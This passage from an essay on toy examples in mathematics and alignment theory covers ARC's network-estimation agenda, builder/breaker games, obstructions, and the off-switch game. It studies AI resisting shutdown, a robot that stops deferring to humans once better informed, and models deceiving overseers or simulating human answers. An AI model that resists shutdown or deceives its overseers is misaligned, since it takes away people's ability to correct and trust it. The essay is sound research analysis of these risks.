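The second phase closed on 17 October, with the winners due a month later. In *Everything we tried*, the entrant 504aldo described 25 ideas that had not worked and a third-order cumulant method that was in about tenth place while using only a quarter of the budget. Such methods are evidently competitive on networks of this shape.

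The first phase doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle is only that a good algorithm exists, not that contestants will find it within weeks. But it does mean that the problem is only partly solved, even for random networks. Wu and colleagues list very deep networks as an open problem, along with narrow networks when very high accuracy is needed.

### A base case without the next step

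ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Such a proof shows that a claim holds for a first case, called the base case, and that if it holds for any case, it also holds for the next. In ARC's plan, the base case is a network with random weights. ARC still has to show that if an algorithm can make good estimates for a network, it can still do so after training adjusts the weights once more.

Treating random networks as the base case of an induction is reasonable in one respect, because every trained network started out random, whereas a magnet does not start out as an Ising chain. But a base case provides no evidence for the inductive step. Pólya's conjecture, for example, holds for the first number it covers but is false in general.

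The step is difficult because the method relies on randomness. Suppose three neurons are each active half the time, and training has made the third active exactly when the first two are in the same state. Any two of them look independent. A method that tracks only averages and covariances will therefore estimate that all three are inactive an eighth of the time, but this never happens, because the third is active whenever the other two are inactive. A third-order cumulant would reveal the connection. But training could link ten neurons in the same way, so that any nine of them look independent and only a tenth-order cumulant would reveal the link. This is the parity problem, which low-order perceptrons cannot solve. A layer of 256 neurons has far too many tenth-order cumulants to track. The random case is solvable because nearly all of them are negligible, but this may not be true of a trained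 network, just as the target may lack the feature that makes the Ising chain solvable.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to give the estimator "advice" about which high-order cumulants matter, and to update this advice at every training step. One idea is to describe a more structured random process that could have produced the trained weights, so that the network again looks like a typical random sample. ARC admits that this does not quite work as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is practically impossible to reverse. The useful structure would then be in the scrambled numbers instead of the weights.

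Analysing only the finished network may also not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights could hide its workings this thoroughly, no analysis of them would succeed. ARC therefore has a second version of its principle, in which an explaining algorithm follows the training process and takes at most a constant factor longer than training itself. ARC would consider even a doubling of the cost of training worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

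ARC's third toy problem, a first attempt at the missing step, uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and training adjusts only the weights from it to the output. ARC does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work here, because the trained weights may make high-order cumulants the largest ones. Its solution first approximates the network with a polynomial and stores the coefficients in the explanation. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but had no efficient method for more moderate sizes.

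Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", referring to problems in which the estimator has to be given information about structure. He thinks good toy examples on simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". Looking for such examples seems the right test, since more success with random networks would not show that these problems can be solved.

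### Does "Obama" after "Barack" need an explanation?

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), doubts that anyone can say what an explanation of a trained network should cover. He set out his objections in a series of posts that ARC recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. His main example is a language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would include the 2008 election and its causes, none of which is inside the network. The network reflects only that the two words go together in its training text.

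So an explanation has to take some facts as given. But if it can take any regularity as given, that could include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which could leave deception undetected. If we require deeper explanations instead, a search for the best one might waste effort on theories the model never used. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. The search might then rediscover Newton's theory of gravity and run out of time before it reached anything relevant to safety.

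An ARC researcher first replied that the theory might be useful without an answer to this question, for example to estimate failures on inputs with an exact mathematical definition. After more thought, he agreed with Matolcsi that every realistic application to alignment would have to address it, because any model worth worrying about has learned from real data.

In 2026 ARC gave a bolder answer, which separates facts about the world that produced the data from facts about the network's own calculations and takes only the first kind as given. ARC was once willing to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact, but it now says an estimator should be able to work out from the rules and the players how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is still a fact about the data, and storing it takes very few parameters. A method that prefers simple facts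 about the data would not accept "the model always behaves well" as one of them, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

Winer also argues for treating the two kinds of fact differently because training has heavily optimised the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nature has not been optimised in this way. Developers can therefore use samples to learn how often people ask for help with homework, but should not rely on them to learn how the model will respond. This argument is convincing for most data, but less so when the inputs come from other AI systems or from people trying to make the model misbehave.

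The new answer makes Matolcsi's question clearer, but it also commits ARC to explaining everything a network computes, which ARC acknowledges is more ambitious. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which must be true for explanations to keep up with training. He gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and he thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

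## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists each case and how it used its small example: to refute a claim, to show that something is possible, to suggest a mechanism or definition, or as the first case of a method.

| Case | Claim at stake | Small example | Use | How people responded | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's formula | V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron | Picture frame, hollow cube | Refutation | Redefinitions and restrictions, then conditions taken from the proof | The Euler characteristic |
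| Cauchy's theorem | A sum of continuous functions is continuous | Fourier's sawtooth | Refutation | Abel restricted the theorem; Seidel went back to the proof | Uniform convergence |
| Ising's chain | Forces between neighbours can keep a solid magnetised | A row of spins | Refutation, in one dimension | Ising extended the result to three dimensions; others doubted it | Peierls's argument for two dimensions |
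| Perceptrons | Simple perceptrons can learn to recognise patterns in general | Parity, connectedness | Refutation | Many readers extended the result to all neural networks | Training methods for networks with more layers |
| Optimisers | An optimiser is whatever makes an outcome much better | Bottle cap, liver | Refutation of a definition | A series of new definitions | No agreed definition, but some useful theorems |
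| Shutdown | The right goals make an agent accept an off switch | Three-step button model, off-switch game | Refutation and possibility | New goals, new kinds of preference | Partial solutions with strong assumptions |
| The vault | Training on easy questions gives honest answers to hard ones | Human simulator | Refutation | New proposals, each with a new counterexample | No worst-case solution; some useful tools |
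| Debate | Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Long argument with one hidden flaw | Refutation | A stability condition | Theorems that cover stable arguments |
| Superposition | Networks can store more features than dimensions | Two features in one number | Possibility, then mechanism | Researchers built sparse autoencoders | Doubts about how common it is in neurons |
| Random networks | Weights can predict behaviour as well as sampling does | Wide networks with random weights | First case of a method | A public contest on deeper networks | Success on shallow networks; trained ones remain open |

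The worst misreadings came from using an example that served one purpose for another. Ising's mathematics was correct, and his chain refutes the idea that Weiss's method works in every dimension, but he used it to draw a conclusion about three-dimensional magnets. The superposition toy model, whose mathematics was also correct, showed what a network can do, and people then used it to explain what language models do.

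The most productive repairs came from re-examining a proof. Seidel repaired Cauchy's theorem this way, and the stability condition in debate came from the same method. In the bottle cap case there was no proof to re-examine, so theorists could only compare each proposed definition of an optimiser with their sense of what an optimiser is.

These cases are well known because something interesting happened in them, so they are poor evidence of how often toy examples mislead people, though they are more useful for showing how it happens.

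### Fixed statements and outside checks

A mathematical conjecture usually keeps the same meaning while people try to prove or refute it. Pólya's conjecture meant the same thing in 1980 as in 1919. Euler's formula was less stable because people disagreed about what a polyhedron was, but they mostly agreed on how to count the corners of a picture frame. In alignment, people often disagree about what the statement itself means. Someone can reject the bottle cap as a counterexample by saying that it really is a weak optimiser, and no calculation will prove them wrong.

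The cases also differ in what people can compare them with. Physicists knew that something was missing from Ising's three-dimensional argument because magnets stay magnetised. Alignment theorists can check some of their examples in a similar way, by running a random network and comparing its average output with the estimate, or by looking for superposition in a language model. Debate is harder to check because the experiments need questions on which flaws are hard to find but someone knows the right answer. When an AI's knowledge matches no human concept, there is nothing yet to compare the vault story with, so a wrong conclusion from such an example could survive for a long time.

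Researchers have proposed several ways to use small examples well despite these problems.

### Counterexamples with probabilities

ARC's builder and breaker work to a worst-case standard. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* keeps the two roles but lets the builder argue only that a plan will probably work. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, and the builder may answer that one is too unlikely to matter if the argument states that assumption.

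Suppose the builder's plan needs at least one of several fair coins to land heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is one in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the builder can ignore the objection. The breaker may also argue that an unlikely counterexample is one of many like it. A hundred independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 0.1%, give a total risk of nearly 10%.

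Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions can fail before a safety argument no longer holds. If three independent assumptions are each 90% likely, an argument that needs two particular ones has an 81% chance of resting on true assumptions. With three arguments, each using a different pair, the chance that at least one rests on true assumptions is 97%. Demski warns that it is easy to inflate such numbers by accepting weak arguments.

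In this version the players cooperate. A good counterexample defeats as many similar plans as possible. A fussy technical objection is a hopeful sign, because it means the breaker could not find a simpler objection. Demski thinks the game also shows which terms need better definitions, since words like "agent" and "optimisation" keep coming up in the gaps in the plans.

In the comments, the researcher TurnTrout objected that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". For example, if developers reward a model for approaching diamonds, a breaker may point out that the model could learn to pursue the reward signal instead of diamonds. TurnTrout would then study which training conditions lead to each result, but fears that players will just abandon ordinary reward training.

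Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument or run the experiment. TurnTrout agreed that the ideal game works this way and limited the complaint to how people seem to play it. But nobody knows how likely training is to produce a human simulator, unlike the odds of a coin flip, and Demski's reply doesn't solve this more basic problem. Without some way to estimate that probability, the builder and the breaker may just disagree about it.

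### Obstructions

In mathematics, an *obstruction* is a known reason why a whole class of methods must fail. Terence Tao gives an example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point. Scientific American reports that many attempts to prove that it cannot relied on the conservation of energy.

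Tao designed an artificial fluid that also conserves energy but does blow up. In real water, a large eddy breaks into several smaller ones, and the energy spreads out until viscosity damps it. Tao switched off some of the interactions between eddies, so that each eddy could pass its energy to only one smaller eddy.

This alone was not enough, because if energy moves on as soon as it arrives, some is always left behind and the energy ends up spread thinly over eddies of many sizes. Tao therefore added a delay, like a series of airlocks, so that the next gate opens only after all the energy has come through the last one. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

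Any proof that real water never blows up must therefore use some property that the artificial fluid lacks. A proof that used only their shared properties would also apply to the artificial fluid, which can blow up. This argument works even if the toy doesn't resemble water in other respects.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment research suffers because people underuse this idea and keep working on approaches they could already know will miss the hard problems. Benson-Tilsen describes one of their candidate obstructions in *the fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023), written under the name tsvibt. A mind that grows beyond human activity gains ideas and skills that people do not share, and these ideas invalidate people's earlier predictions and specifications of how it will affect the world. If this is right, an alignment method that relies on a fixed description of the AI's thinking will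 stop working as the AI learns.

The main objection is that this argument rests on what seems likely, whereas Tao's obstruction is a theorem. The argument does not define the class of methods it excludes, and some of those methods may work well enough on the systems people build. Minsky and Papert proved obstructions for low-order perceptrons, but their claim about networks with more layers was only a guess, and it was wrong.

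Alignment theory does have a few obstructions of the mathematical kind. One is Li and colleagues' lower bound for debate, which means that a much faster protocol cannot rely on human verdicts alone. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* describes further lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment, which apply even in best-case scenarios. These results are narrower than Benson-Tilsen's argument, but a researcher can tell from them exactly which assumption a new method has to avoid.

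### Practising on something close to the real system

Another piece of advice is to avoid toy examples when a realistic experiment is possible. A solution may depend on details of large models that no small example contains, and working with those models teaches researchers practical skills they will need later. The shutdown experiments support this view because they found that clear instructions stopped three leading models from resisting shutdown, which a game with two utility functions could not have shown.

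A positive result in a realistic experiment may have little to do with the idea that inspired the experiment, because a large model has so many parts. For example, the clear traces in the first secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues came from the choice of training data. Such causes are easier to isolate in a smaller setup.

The more serious objection is that results from today's models may not apply to future ones. Demski compares this to judging the landscape beyond the next hill from this side of it. A current model that accepts shutdown is good evidence about similar models, but it may be poor evidence about one that can plan around its developers. Toy examples have the same problem, so the objection is a reason to combine the two approaches rather than return to working only on paper.

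*the shortest path between scylla and charybdis* describes two opposite ways research can fail. It can be so concrete that its findings do not generalise to more advanced AI in time, or so abstract that they do not connect to practice in time. The essay suggests looking for what makes several different plans fail and working on that, becoming only as abstract as the problem requires. This is sensible, but people can still disagree about how much abstraction a problem requires.

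### Varying the simplifications

The biologist Richard Levins suggested in 1966 that scientists could learn to trust simplified models by comparing several that make different false assumptions. If the models all lead to the same result, that result probably comes from what they have in common. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later divided this *robustness analysis* into steps: finding a result that several models share, identifying the common structure that produces it, and testing how far the result survives further changes.

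One of Weisberg's examples is an old result about insecticides. Let *V* be the number of pests and *P* the number of predators that eat them. In the simplest model, they change at these rates:

- pests: *rV* − *aVP*
- predators: *bVP* − *mP*

Both populations stay constant when *P* = *r*/*a* and *V* = *m*/*b*. With *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.001 and *m* = 0.2, this means 50 predators and 200 pests. An insecticide that kills both lowers *r* and raises *m*. If each changes by 0.1, the balance moves to 40 predators and 300 pests, so the insecticide increases the number of pests.

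This model unrealistically lets pests multiply without limit when there are no predators. Subtracting a crowding term, 0.0005*V², from the pests' growth rate corrects that. The balance is then 200 pests and 40 predators before spraying, and 300 pests and 25 predators after it. The predator numbers differ from those in the original model, but spraying still increases the number of pests. In both models, the predator population holds steady only when there are enough pests for predator births to match deaths, so killing more predators raises the number of pests needed.

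The philosophers of biology Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that a result shared by several false models may still be false, because the models may all rely on the same false assumption. This happened to Ising. He in effect tested the robustness of his single-chain result on a bundle of parallel chains, and he got the same result because both models could grow in only one direction.

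Robustness analysis is therefore most useful when people vary the assumption most likely to produce the result. For research on how training works, AISI's agenda similarly calls for a systematic catalogue of the differences between real training and theoretical models, so that researchers can either be reasonably sure that a difference does not matter or understand its effect.

### Questions to ask of a toy example

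The cases suggest four questions.

1. **What makes the example solvable?** In Ising's chain, one disagreement between neighbours is enough to separate the two halves.
2. **Does the conclusion depend on that feature?** The proof that a perceptron with small units cannot compute parity depends on the fact that training changes only the last layer.
3. **What happens when that feature varies?** Peierls moved from a row to a grid and got the opposite result.
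4. **Which use does someone claim for it?** The superposition toy passes easily as proof that something is possible, but needs much more support as an explanation of real neurons.

In the off-switch game, a robot can take an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, or wait for a human to decide. The game is easy to solve because the human knows the action's value and is the robot's only source of further information. The conclusion that the robot should wait depends on both features, so these are the features worth varying.

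If the human errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5 instead of 6, and the robot still waits. Next, go back to a perfect human and let the robot run a test of its own that is right 95% of the time. Relying on the test is worth

10 × 0.6 × 0.95 − 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 5.5,

so the robot still prefers to wait. Now make both changes, and suppose that the human's errors are unrelated to the test's. Waiting for the human is worth 5 and relying on the test is worth 5.5. Nor does it help to run the test and then ask. After a favourable result the action has a 97% chance of being good, so the robot does better to act at once, and after an unfavourable one it does better to switch itself off.

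| | Robot has no test | Robot's test is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | waits | waits |
| Human errs one time in ten | waits | decides for itself |

The robot's deference disappears when the robot becomes better informed than the person, as developers should expect a very capable system to be. Someone who varied one feature at a time would have wrongly concluded that the deference was robust. Deference also fails in Carey's games with a faulty robot and in the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, which vary other features.

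The off-switch game proves that an agent can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. To work as a mechanism for keeping capable AI systems under control, it needs something to replace the human's advantage in knowledge.

### AI systems that find counterexamples

Finding a counterexample used to be the slow part in many of these cases. In 2026 AI systems found counterexamples to several famous conjectures, starting with the map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture. They also produced proofs. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns covering a network with loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) quotes a mathematician who says the proof is surprisingly short.

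In October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI later corrected or withdrew some of the papers, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

Many of the most important results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This makes errors in the reasoning much less likely, but people still have to decide whether the proved statement is the one they wanted.

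| Conjecture | What the AI-generated counterexample shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | It fails in three variables | The case of two variables |
| Smooth flow (Navier–Stokes) | A fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force | A fluid with no outside force |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré | At least one exotic four-sphere exists | How many there are |

OpenAI produced the Navier–Stokes result in September, using 10,000 AI agents (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The agents reached a proof in about 88 hours and took another 17 to write and check it in Lean, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026). Awan points out that the official wording of the prize problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid. The better-known question is about a fluid without one. In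 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page, AI-assisted proof that a fluid can also blow up without an outside force. They had not yet released the main numerical calculation behind the proof when Faisal (2026) reported on it in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*.

The four-dimensional Poincaré result followed in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that two spaces can match under continuous maps without matching under smooth ones. For example, *y* = *x*³ is a smooth, reversible map of the number line, but its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth because it is infinitely steep at zero. The identity map still matches the line with itself smoothly, so one map with a non-smooth inverse doesn't show that two spaces differ smoothly. A sphere is *exotic* only if *every* continuous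 match with the ordinary sphere fails to be smooth in at least one direction.

OpenAI's model proved that such a sphere exists in four dimensions. Its papers also state that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof covers only the existence of one. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that the papers contain two routes to a counterexample and that only one has a Lean proof. Morrison helped develop the method behind the other route and has invited people to use their AI systems to formalise it. An outside audit, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), first checks whether the Lean statement matches the conjecture without hidden assumptions.

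That question has already led to a dispute in another case. Mathematicians can assign an algebra to a group, and different groups sometimes have the same algebra. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens for groups that satisfy two extra conditions. An OpenAI model constructed two groups as a counterexample, with 37,000 lines of Lean code. A day later, J. L. Nielsen objected that one of the groups fails both conditions (梦晨, 2026, *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, "Mathematician rejects OpenAI's solved conjecture within 24 hours").

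Nielsen offers several possible explanations, with different consequences. If the Lean code defines one of the conditions wrongly, the proof may not be about Connes's conjecture. If the group in the code just differs from the one in the written description, the description needs correcting but the conjecture is still false.

梦晨 also mentions an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems that produced 4,833 findings. These include theorems that are true only because nothing meets their conditions, much as "every diagonal cuts a face in two" is true of a cylinder because it has no diagonals. All of them had passed the computer's checks. The article repeats Tao's warning that a checked proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant.

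AI has moved some of the difficulty in mathematics to choosing the right statement, which was already much of the difficulty in alignment theory. AI systems could still help a great deal. The first preprint on prover-estimator debate contained a false main theorem, and an attempt to prove it in Lean would have exposed the mistake. An AI system could also search for strange objects that meet a proposed definition of "agent". But the bottle cap is a counterexample only because people are sure that it is not an optimiser, and a proof checker cannot make that judgement.

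ARC's matching sampling principle is a good example of the risk. An AI system could have proved the flawed first version by letting the explanation contain the answer, and Lean would have accepted the proof. ARC would still have had to notice that it had asked for the wrong thing.
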